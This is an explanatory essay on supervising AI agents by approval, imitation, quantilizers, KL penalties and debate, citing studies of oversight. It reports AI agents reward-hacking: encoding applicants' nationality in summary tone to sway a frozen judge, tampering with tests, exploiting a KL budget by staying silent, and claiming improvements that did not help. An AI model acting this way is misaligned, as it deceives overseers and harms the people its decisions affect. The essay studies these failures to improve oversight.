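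They have not compared all six in a realistic setting, so the order is based more on their reasoning about incentives than on measurement. They did test using the score of a finished task as the approval.

### Hacking returns with a frozen model

Ordinary training in the loan task had already taught the agent to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the agent wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned of "very little disposable income". The invented data favoured accepting her if she was Welsh and rejecting her if she was English, and the agent's later decisions matched the tone of its summaries.

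MONA had stopped the agent from conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries when a language model rated them. Farquhar and colleagues then kept the one-step horizon but changed the source of approval. They gave each summary to a frozen model, one that training no longer changes, and used its decision to accept or reject the application as the approval. The agent quickly learned to put nationality back into the tone. The frozen model responded to the tone, so changing an applicant's nationality once again changed the decisions.

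A frozen model can't learn a code together with the agent, but the agent can still exploit it as a judge. The model already treats a gloomy summary as a reason to reject, so the agent only has to learn how it reacts. In a related test that combined ordinary training with a frozen decision-maker, the researchers concluded that the agent first learns a hack that needs little coordination between the two steps. Later in training, it finds a better hack that does need coordination.

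The comparison kept the task and the agent's horizon the same, so neither can explain the difference in results. It used only one task, built so that nationality always predicted the right answer, so it can't show how often such hacks would appear elsewhere. But it does show that a short horizon alone does not prevent outcome optimisation. For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues reject step labels computed from final answers, such as those in *Math-Shepherd*.

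### Slower routes for outcomes

MONA's theorem covers the incentives within one episode. Results can also influence an agent between episodes or between training runs, if overseers learn from them or developers use them to choose among trained models. The argument below is an inference from the theorem's limits that the experiments did not test.

Suppose the provider's overseer moves a plan's estimate halfway towards the measured result each time the company tries the plan. The booklet's estimate starts at 7 and drops to 5 after the booklet earns 3. The familiar staffing plan now has the highest estimate, 6, and it earns 6, so the company keeps using it. Learning from results has raised the true value from 2 to 6. The address check's estimate stays at 1 because the company never tries it.

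This protection can weaken if the agent proposes a bad plan in small steps. Say the agent proposes one more question on the complaints form, and the overseer approves because the answer would help engineers find faults. Complaints fall slightly because a few customers give up. The overseer takes this as evidence that detailed forms help engineers and gives the next question a higher rating. After a year of added questions, most customers abandon the form. Training used a one-step horizon and never rewarded the agent for influencing the overseer, but the overseer's estimates have still drifted towards the measured results.

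Overseers must be free to learn from results, because that is how anyone learns to forecast, but it matters which results they look at. An overseer who phoned some customers each month would find out why complaints were falling and would stop approving new questions.

Selection by developers can undo the protection faster. Suppose a developer trains $n$ agents on approval, with different random settings, and releases the one that leads to the fewest complaints. If a share $q$ of the runs happens to produce an agent that breaks the form, and no other agent scores higher, the chance that the developer releases such an agent is

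$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 1%, the chance is about 5% for five runs and 63% for a hundred. The developer optimises over whole episodes even though training did not.

Choosing among finished agents still optimises less strongly than outcome training, because it can only pick from behaviour that arose by chance, whereas outcome training can build up a hack over thousands of small adjustments. The difference shrinks if the developer starts each new round of training from the last winner, since behaviours that happen to reduce complaints can then accumulate. To keep the protection, the developer could choose agents by approval and use the complaint count only as an alarm. If complaints fall much further than the overseer predicted, somebody should find out why before releasing the agent.

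### Goals that arise inside the agent

An agent may come to pursue outcomes while earning approval, even if no measured outcome affects that approval. Christiano raised this possibility in his 2014 essay on approval-directed agents, in which an agent, Arthur, has to predict what his overseer, Hugh, will approve of. Arthur might perform a calculation because it will help him predict well. He would then be pursuing the goal of predicting well in his thinking, even if his outward acts followed Hugh's approval.

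Christiano answers that Arthur's internal decisions could follow approval too. Arthur would perform the calculation because Hugh would rate that decision highly. If Hugh's judgments are coherent, steps he approves of should add up to behaviour he approves of. Christiano thinks this could be safer than rating only the final act. If Arthur just maximised Hugh's rating, he might look for acts that Hugh overrates, but Hugh wouldn't approve of the decision to look for them.

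This can't continue indefinitely, because checking whether Hugh would approve is itself a calculation made of smaller steps, and at some point the program just follows its instructions. Christiano replies that the same is true of goal-directed programs, whose low-level rules a programmer chooses because they tend to serve the goal. In Arthur's case, the programmer chooses rules because they tend to produce acts that Hugh likes. A commenter objected that internal approval only moves Hugh's rating errors down a level. The reply was that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes the actions.

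Christiano's answer suits a program whose internal decisions someone can list and rate. Gradual training of a neural network changes millions or billions of connections at once to make the final act score better, and nobody lists or rates the intermediate calculations. A network trained on approval could therefore develop the goal-seeking that Christiano wanted to replace.

Short-sighted training can produce behaviour that looks ahead. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn by predicting one piece of text at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes says that an agent with a long time to think before each step would learn to break problems into subgoals, invent new strategies and notice what it is confused about, because these abilities improve its proposals. It would also learn to work out how the auditors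 will react, because that earns higher ratings. An agent could use all these abilities to make one approved proposal the start of an irreversible plan.

To optimise for outcomes, the agent would also need preferences about the longer term. Byrnes considers this a massive unsolved problem, even with one-step training. Karnofsky thinks it is noticeably less likely to cause trouble than rewarding an agent for pursuing unintended results. Byrnes is worried only about agents that think a lot within each step, and he warns that his view may not apply to language models. Current language models often think at length before they act, although developers can read much of that thinking.

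The risk may also depend on how far ahead the approver looks. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, even if the episodes are short. MONA seems to fit this description, because it rewards actions for their long-term usefulness. If Carlsmith is right, an agent trained only on immediate rewards would be safer in this respect than a MONA agent, though much less useful.

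Ngo thought an agent's own intentions mattered more than the incentives in training. He argued that an agent was very unlikely to stumble on a way to tamper with its training code, so an agent that did tamper must already have wanted to. The coding experiment by Wong, Engels and Nanda counts against his argument. Their small model learned to tamper with its tests although nobody had told it how, so rewards can evidently teach at least simple kinds of tampering. But MONA would not have prevented this example, because the model did all of the tampering in a single answer.

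Redwood Research raises a related worry that agents that want reward itself might respond to incentives from outside their training, such as a promise to reinforce their past actions far in the future. Developers can set the horizon of their own training signal, but they can't stop other people from making such offers. An agent that cared about these offers could have reason to plan many steps ahead even though its developers trained it with a one-step horizon.

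Farquhar and colleagues concede that removing the incentive for multi-step hacks does not guarantee that an agent will avoid them. For example, if developers give a model a character, that character may lead it to hacks that its training never encouraged. This version of the objection shows that approval does not prove an agent has no long-term aims. But it gives little reason to return to outcome reward, which leaves the same possibility open and also reinforces successful hacks.

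## Copying human methods, and how far that can go

Developers can also train without scores. In *imitation*, training reinforces an act only if a person took it in the same situation. This is the strictest way to reward approved means, because the only approved means are the ones people already use.

To train an imitator, developers record what people do and teach the agent to predict their next act. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the agent gives to act $a$ in situation $s$, training minimises the average of

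$$-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

over the acts people really took. For example, suppose that when a customer reports a slow connection, the internet provider's staff test the line 70% of the time and send a new router 30% of the time. An agent that gives the line test a probability of $p$ has an average loss of $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The agent therefore learns to do what the staff do, as often as they do it, including their bad habits. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict human text, is a kind of imitation.

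### Why copying seems safe

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano calls an agent that imitates people a copycat. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Its users can be confident that it won't devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world, unless they would do that in its place. Nobody has to foresee or recognise such a scheme, because the agent has no reason to do things that people don't do.

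Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had it. An imitator that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an advanced imitator might be dangerous. One of these, which they trace to Yudkowsky, is that good prediction requires deciding what to think about. Some part of the imitator might make those decisions to make predictions more accurate, and might realise that controlling the world would help. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's decisions have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. The simplest model that fits its experience is one in which its influence ends there, so it would have no reason to think it could affect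 the outside world. This reply is plausible, but it depends on which model the part would find simplest, which nobody has measured.

Even a perfect imitator will do strange things at the same rate as people do. If a person would do something disastrous in one decision out of a million, an imitator that makes a million independent decisions has about a 63% chance of doing it at least once. A company that replaces 50 employees with 50,000 copies of them should expect 1,000 times as many rare disasters.

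A bigger problem is that agents often can't copy people exactly. Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over in almost exactly the way the person does.

The person never stacks blocks slowly but does fail 5% of the time, so by many natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. But the person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly. Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that an agent will do only what its user would do, and that users shouldn't want this guarantee. One alternative he suggests is to have someone rate how well each act reproduces the intended behaviour, which makes imitation a form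 of approval.

### Choosing among the better human-like plans

An agent that only imitates people ignores any measure of success, even one that is mostly right. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed a compromise between imitating and maximising, called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would choose the most profitable plan. A quantilizer considers the plans a person might choose, ranks them by expected profit and picks at random from the best fraction $q$.

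With $q = 1$, this is plain imitation. With $q = 0.1$, the agent picks from the top tenth, and each plan in that tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was for the person. More generally, no plan can become more than $1/q$ times as likely. If $D(a)$ is the person's probability of choosing plan $a$, $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's, and $h(a)$ is the harm the measure overlooks, which is never negative, then

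$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

So expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the person's. Taylor also showed that no other method gets a higher expected score under the same limit on how much likelier a plan can become.

Suppose the provider's staff would choose a plan that breaks the complaints form once in 10,000 tries, and that this plan gets the best score. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer picks it once in 1,000 tries, and with $q = 0.01$, once in 100. With $q = 0.0001$, it picks the plan every time. A smaller $q$ makes the agent better at reducing complaints, but the company can't tell how small is too small without knowing how often its staff would choose such plans. Farquhar and colleagues likewise object that it is difficult to choose the fraction and the right set of plans to draw from.

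The bound also assumes that the agent draws a whole plan once. If the agent instead quantilizes each of 20 successive steps with $q = 0.5$, a particular sequence of steps can become $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as likely. An agent that seems only slightly selective at each step could therefore be very selective over a long task.

### Staying close to an imperfect copy

Developers of language models often use a related method. They start with an imitator, $\pi_0$, and train it to earn reward minus a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. The penalty is based on the *KL divergence*, which measures how differently two policies behave:

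$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

For a reward $R$ and a penalty of weight $\lambda$, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

An act that the imitator never takes keeps a probability of 0. But unlike a quantilizer, this policy has no fixed limit on how much more likely a rare act can become. Suppose the imitator breaks the complaints form once in a million times, for a reward of 12, and otherwise rearranges shifts, for a reward of 6. The trained agent breaks the form about 0.04% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 14% of the time with $\lambda = 0.5$, and 77% of the time with $\lambda = 0.4$. Farquhar and colleagues object that this kind of distance has no direct connection to how dangerous an act is or how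 hard it is to supervise.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) identify a deeper problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The penalty keeps the agent close to a model of people, and that model can differ from the people themselves. Suppose the staff would never read a customer's private messages, but the imitator hasn't seen enough of their work to rule this out and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that matches the imitator, reading messages once in 1,000 times, has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the staff.

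Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this uncertainty. Take any program that predicts the staff's behaviour, and add an instruction to start maximising reward when a specified event first happens. Until then, the longer program makes the same predictions as the original, so past data cannot favour the original over it. An ideal imitator considers every possible program and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. If the added instruction takes $k$ bits, the imitator must give the switch a probability of at least roughly $2^{-k}$. An agent can therefore make the switch within a KL budget of about $k$ bits, and then keep maximising reward without using any more of the budget.

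More data from the staff helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that these events run out extremely slowly, so the largest safe budget hardly grows as the imitator improves.

No real system is an ideal imitator of this kind, but the researchers tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and another, trained with reinforcement learning, played a teacher. The teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for each conversation instead of a penalty, and measured it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

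When allowed to diverge from the unmodified model by 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program counted an empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The first few silences used much of the 20 nats, but after them the unmodified model also gave silence a high probability, so staying silent added very little divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher's over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

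A budget of 10 nats lets the agent do something that the imitator would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the real training conversations had a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. If they are right, the imitator overestimated how often people do this, and reinforcement learning trained the agent to exploit the error. Quantilizers that draw from a learned imitator have the same weakness, because their limit on expected harm is then a multiple of the imitator's expected harm, not the person's.

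This is decent evidence that a modest KL budget can't stop an agent from behaving in ways people wouldn't. It is weaker evidence of danger, since the behaviour was merely unhelpful. The experiment also had only seven runs, and the researchers discarded one because the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward.

One proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, if one model assigns 90% to testing the line and 10% to reading private messages, and another assigns 100% to testing the line, the imitator gives testing the line 90% and reading messages 0%. In the remaining 10% of cases, it asks a person what to do. If the set includes an accurate model of the person, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the person.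 Nobody knows how to build a practical version, so the remedy remains untested.

### The ceiling on imitation

An agent that perfectly copies a group of people chooses each act as often as they do on average. Its results are therefore an average of theirs and can't be better than the best person's. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for an imitator trained on several experts who all face the same situations equally often.

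They also show that an agent can get past this ceiling by always choosing the action that people choose most often. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a chess position and the rest split evenly between four bad ones. An imitator that copies these proportions finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that picks the most popular move finds it every time. But if 60% of players fall for the same trap, the second imitator always falls for it too.

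Zhang and colleagues trained small language models to predict moves from the records of online chess games. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. When the first two models almost always chose their most likely move, both played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had copied. The third did not play better than the players it had copied. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players' moves vary less, so their mistakes don't cancel out as well, and they found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups.

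The first model's improvement came largely from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that it avoided occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues say their results show only the removal of errors and are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

Christiano also suggests raising the limit on what an imitator can do by having it copy people who have help. If an AI system handles a robot's basic movements, a person can demonstrate tasks that would be too difficult by hand, and a second system can learn to imitate the two together. Imitation could also make a person's best work much faster to produce, if an agent can reproduce in seconds what took the person a week. But the agent would still be limited to methods that some person, with or without help, had used.

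How much this limit reduces performance depends on the task, and in Go the reduction is large. DeepMind (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compared it with a network of the same design trained to predict human experts' moves. The human-trained network predicted those moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences but eventually played previously unknown variations more often.

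So predicting experts better did not make the human-trained program better at winning. The comparison shows how much performance a program can lose by imitating people, but it doesn't show that this loss would outweigh the danger of new methods in a task where the measure of success is wrong.

### Doing better than the person who approves

Advance approval can produce better results than imitation even if the overseer cannot do the task well. Suppose an overseer steers the corridor robot by remote control but is easily distracted. At each step, the overseer takes the right action with 40% probability, and otherwise the robot stands still. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the overseer's average return from the start is about 0.16, and a perfect imitator gets the same. An imitator that always picks the overseer's most common action gets nothing, because it always stands still at the desk.

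Now suppose the overseer instead rates each possible action. The rating is an accurate forecast of the return if the robot takes that action and the distracted overseer steers from then on. Rolling towards the shelf is rated about 0.18, and standing still 0.14. The agent therefore rolls, and it also takes the right action at every later step. Its return is 0.48, the best possible, although the overseer never forecast a delivery that good.

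This works in general. Let $V_o(s)$ be the overseer's expected return from state $s$, and let $Q_o(s,a)$ be the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ and the overseer does the rest. The overseer chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi_o(a \mid s)$, so

$$V_o(s) = \sum_a \pi_o(a \mid s)\,Q_o(s,a) \;\le\; \max_a Q_o(s,a)$$

because an average can't exceed the highest value in it. Taking the best-rated action once and then handing control back to the overseer is therefore at least as good as letting the overseer do everything. The same is true at the next step, so the agent can take the best-rated action there as well, and so on to the end of the task. Farquhar and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that MONA, given such ratings, does at least as well as the overseer.

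The proof assumes that the ratings are exactly right and that the agent always finds the best-rated action. Like the earlier result about optimal behaviour, it is about the reward that the overseer forecasts, even if that reward is flawed.

Small advantages can add up over a long task. Suppose a repair requires ten decisions, and all of them must be right. A person who finds the right act 70% of the time, independently for each decision, succeeds with a probability of

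$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$$

If a judge looking at a list of options that includes the right act recognises it 95% of the time, an agent guided by that judge succeeds with a probability of

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The agent completes the repair about twenty times as often as the person, even if the same person is the judge. This assumes that people find it much easier to recognise the right act than to think of it.

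The reason the person gets 30% of decisions wrong also matters. If the mistakes are random slips, an imitator that always picks the person's most common choice could get all ten decisions right without a judge. If the person usually gets the same three decisions wrong, copying the most common choice repeats those mistakes every time. Approval has the clearest advantage in the second case, because the judge may recognise a good act that the person would rarely or never think of.

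An overseer who rates each action by what the overseer could do next will reject a first step that pays off only when followed by an unfamiliar second one. AlphaGo Zero gets past this kind of limit by improving repeatedly. Before each move, it searches ahead using its current network's estimates, which produces slightly better play than the network alone. Training then teaches the network to imitate that play by predicting the moves selected by the search. The next search uses the improved network, so a first step that once looked useless can look good after the program has learned the second.

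An overseer could do something similar by re-rating each act based on how the improved agent would continue. But the new ratings would still have to be forecasts, because rating acts by the agent's measured results would be ordinary outcome training.

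## How good the overseer has to be

The fourth premise of the safety argument is that acts an overseer approves of are rarely seriously harmful. This premise is weakest when the overseer can't follow the reasons for an act, which will happen more often as agents come to know more than the people who rate them.

### Signing off on a plan nobody understands

Paul Christiano described the problem in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse because they don't understand the argument. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large part of what their AI could do.

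The right choice depends on the stakes. Suppose an opaque plan scores well on some measure. If it is good, it gains $G$, if it is bad, it loses $L$, and refusing it gains nothing. When $p$ is the chance that the plan is good, people should allow it only if

$$pG - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

With $G = 10$ and $L = 100$, the overseer needs to be about 91% sure that a plan is good. If the loss from a bad plan were 1,000, they would need to be 99% sure, and if it were only 10, they would need to be more than 50% sure.

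An overseer can help by sorting the plans. Let $g$ be the share of these plans that are good, $t$ the chance that the overseer approves a good one, and $f$ the chance that the overseer approves a bad one. Following the overseer's verdict is better than refusing everything if

$$\frac{t}{f} > \frac{1-g}{g}\cdot\frac{L}{G}$$

If a good plan gains 10, a bad one loses 100, and half the plans are good, the overseer has to be more than ten times as likely to approve a good plan as a bad one. If 90% are good, a ratio of about 1.1 is enough. If only 10% are good, the ratio has to be above 90. An agent that searches harder for plans that score well will probably find more that exploit mistakes in the measure, which lowers $g$, the share of plans that are good. An overseer whose judgment stays the same can therefore become inadequate as the agent improves.

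### Checking an answer and finding one

Most hopes for overseers rest on the idea that judging a plan is easier than making one. This is true of some problems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses the example of a logical formula, which is in effect a long list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Fifty variables have about a quadrillion possible combinations, so finding one that meets every condition may take a very long search. But if an AI supplies a combination that works, anyone can confirm it by checking each condition. Research on supervising stronger AI systems generally assumes that their tasks have some such structure, which would let an AI show people that its answers are correct even if they couldn't have found those answers themselves.

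It is harder to prove that a plan is safe than to prove that it is harmful. One bad effect is enough to prove harm, but proving safety requires ruling out every bad effect the plan might have. Similarly, one working combination of values proves that a logical formula can be satisfied, but there is usually no equally short proof that no such combination exists.

Steven Byrnes doubts that judging is easier, even when the auditor only has to judge whether a step is useful. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he imagines an AI that is designing an airplane and proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The auditor can't tell whether this is an excellent question without knowing a great deal about the design so far, aerospace engineering and metallurgy. Recognising that the question is reasonable isn't enough either. An agent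 trained only on the rating of its next step isn't trained to make the airplane fly, so the auditor has to pick out the one proposal that advances the project from a thousand or a million that look similar.

The auditor has to be very accurate when useful proposals are rare. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is useful, and the auditor always gives it the top rating but also gives the top rating to 1% of the rest. About ten useless proposals then share the top rating with the useful one. An agent trained on these ratings that picks among the top-rated proposals at random makes the useful one only about 9% of the time, even though the auditor is right about 99% of proposals.

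Byrnes thinks an auditor might have to redo much of the project to do better. The amount of work alone may not rule this out, because developers audit only a sample of steps. If they picked one random step in each project and redid everything before it, the audit would take about half as much work as the project, on average. The bigger difficulty is that the agent may be the only one able to redo the work, in which case no amount of auditing time would give a person the missing context.

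Byrnes's other objection is about requests for information. In the example, an AI working on a laser sensor for cars says it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit on laser intensity, and asks to buy the official safety standard for $225. It may already know the answer. The auditor can check whether they would be uncertain themselves, but the AI has worked on the project for longer, and the auditor may have experience the AI lacks, so one's uncertainty is a poor guide to the other's. Training therefore produces requests that sound useful, whether or not they are.

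The overseer's accuracy hardly matters when a request is cheap. If the standard would prevent a $10,000 redesign whenever the AI really didn't know the rule, it is worth buying as long as there is more than a 2.25% chance that the AI doesn't know. If the AI instead asked for a $9,000 laboratory test, the auditor would need to be 90% sure that it didn't know. Accuracy also matters more when the information is dangerous to hand over. The internet provider's agent might say that it needs to read customers' private messages to diagnose faults, and an overseer who can't tell whether this is true may approve.

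### Judges who see only the agent's account

An agent that explains its own plan is like a lone adviser, an arrangement researchers call *consultancy*, and people judge badly when they hear from only one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which the lone adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate than when they heard two opposing advisers. When the advisers were people, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

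A judge can also go wrong when nobody is trying to mislead it. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an AI agent repeatedly edit a website to get more people to sign up. A simulator calculated how many people would sign up after each edit, using a method the agent couldn't see. In one version, the website kept every change the agent believed was an improvement. In another, a stronger model decided which changes to keep after reading the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts. It had instructions to reject changes by default and a warning that decorative additions can put visitors off.

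The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 attempts across the main experiment, but 56% of its changes did nothing or reduced sign-ups. In one run that relied on the agent's own verdict, it reported six improvements in a row. The first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three were a line of social proof, a second email box and a customer's testimonial. All are standard marketing advice, but sign-ups fell to 91 after the agent added them.

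The stronger judge did better, but it still accepted 40% of the changes that didn't help, compared with about 63% of those that did. This made it only about 1.6 times as likely to accept a good change as a bad one. That ratio is useful on a website, where a bad change hurts about as much as a good one helps, but it is far short of the ratio of ten in the example above.

Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task in which success depended on features visible in the files, such as whether the page had a form and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge made no mistakes. They conclude that its weakness was in what it could see, not how well it reasoned, and that a better judge wouldn't be enough. The first conclusion is convincing for their experiment, but the second is less convincing because the simulator followed a simple made-up rule in which a testimonial could only do harm by making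 the page longer, which the judge couldn't have learned from knowledge of real customers. The experiment was also a pilot, with three runs of each version. An overseer with experience of real customers has more information to use than this judge did, but even an expert may be guessing at the rule in an unfamiliar situation.

### Strengthening the overseer as the agent improves

Christiano would handle the particle accelerator case by making the overseer stronger. In his procedure, *iterated amplification*, a person first trains a weak AI. Once it is useful, the person uses several copies of it as assistants, and together they train a slightly better version. Copies of that version become the new assistants, and the process repeats. By the end, the person does very little of the judging.

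Christiano told 80,000 Hours to picture one clever worker overseen by 20 others who are very slightly less clever. None of the 20 can match the worker's insight alone, but they may be able to divide the question "how good was this action?" into easier questions and share them out. At the internet provider, one assistant could read the code of the new address check, another could run it on 1,000 real addresses, and a third could count the complaints it would have blocked. The overseer would then know that the check rejects most customers, which nobody would learn from its description, but only if somebody in the group thought to ask these questions.

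The group's second task is to make sure the new AI behaves well outside training. One way is to invent situations that might tempt it to misbehave and that it can't distinguish from real ones. Christiano said researchers understood this task less well than the first. He also reported a common criticism of the whole scheme, that anyone who knew how to organise 20 AIs into a trustworthy group smarter than its members would already have solved the problem the scheme is meant to solve.

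Even if the group can supervise the AI at first, it may fall behind as the AI improves. Gabriel Alfour raised this with Christiano in December 2022, in a written discussion published by Alfour's company, Conjecture. In his thought experiment, the supervisors can judge plans up to one day ahead, and the planning AI learns to avoid plans that turn out badly within that time. It then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a plan that would go wrong much later. The supervisors see no problem and approve it.

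Christiano asked how the planner could learn to look years ahead without the supervisor learning to do the same. In the version he and Alfour discussed, the planner and the supervising AI are parts of the same network, trained on the same experience. The planner earns reward for plans that a person, with the supervisor's help, rates highly. The supervisor earns reward for answers that the person judges accurate, such as a forecast of how a machine will affect a room's temperature. If the planner consults a calculator, both see the result. Alfour suggested that the planner might go online, try ten techniques and find that the tenth one works. Christiano replied that the supervisor would learn from the same ten attempts.

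Sharing knowledge between the planner and the supervisor is a good reply to the claim that only the planner would improve, but it doesn't guarantee that the supervisor will report that knowledge. Suppose the network has learned that the address check will cut complaints by blocking them. The supervisor could earn a high grade by saying so, but if the person grading the answer already believes that customers will be more satisfied, it could also earn one by saying that. Christiano accepted that this gap was possible, and said his own work focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers.

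Alfour also worried that the planner would come to rely on so many outside tools that the supervisor would see less and less of the thinking that mattered. Christiano thought this shifted the problem elsewhere without explaining it, because an AI that people had aligned would have its own reasons to keep the larger system under control and would be at least as able to do so as they were.

The evidence on whether judges can keep up with stronger models is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work from 2022 in which larger models produced answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. It also cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, such as finding a hidden flaw in a program. Every oversight method in that study succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

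### Setting two AIs against each other

Debate, proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018, gives the overseer a critic. One AI defends a plan and another attacks it, and the overseer decides who won. The critic can choose any line of attack. If even its best attack fails, that suggests that all the others would have failed as well. In symbols, a plan $a$ survives two rounds if

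$$\forall c_1\; \exists r_1\; \forall c_2\; \exists r_2 : \quad v(a, c_1, r_1, c_2, r_2) = 1$$

Every objection $c_1$ has a reply $r_1$ such that every further objection $c_2$ has a reply $r_2$ that satisfies the judge $v$. With ten options at each turn, there are 10,000 possible debates, but the judge has to read only one if both sides argue as well as possible and the judge evaluates the last exchange correctly.

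A critic would help the provider's overseer a good deal with the address check, because it could name an ordinary address that the check rejects. It would help less with the router restarts, because if no engineer has diagnosed the fault and the defender can't explain it either, the critic can truthfully object that there is no known reason to restart anything. Debate seems better suited to lowering $f$, the approval of bad plans, than to getting good plans approved when nobody can explain why they are good.

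Christiano had doubts about how far debate could go. He knew of no great examples of human debates that bridged a really large gap in expertise, and he found it intimidating to imagine someone who knows no calculus judging two quantum physicists. He was most concerned that nobody knew whether debate, even with an ideal judge free of human bias, favours the accurate answer or the one that is easier to defend.

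*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports several experiments with a total of 507 human judges. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. The judges chose between two statements, one of them false, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

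Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A lone adviser did not help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly did better, but guessing would give 50%. If judges are wrong equally often about true and false statements, a judge with 57.6% accuracy accepts true statements only 1.4 times as often as false ones.

A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, close to the 66% expected from a simple majority of seven independent judges who are each right 57.6% of the time. No way of combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. AI judges presumably share many of their mistakes, which is a bad sign for an overseer made of 20 copies of one model. When AI judges of the same kind discussed their answers, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

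Single AI judges had mixed results too. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be due to chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so it had less room to help them than it did people.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps an AI judge. One copy of a strong model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second copy acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did significantly better with the critic than when it heard only from the model that gave the answer. It gained 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The critic mainly made the judge accept wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points,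 and made little difference to how often it rejected right ones.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge repeated the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic has something to add and the judge verifies it, though they caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A single criticism worked about as well as a full exchange of arguments, so developers may be able to get most of the benefit without the full exchange.

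The fall in false approvals matters most for the safety argument. A judge that approves 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones has a ratio of 4. If a critic cuts the approval rate for bad plans to 10%, the ratio doubles to 8, which is still below 10.

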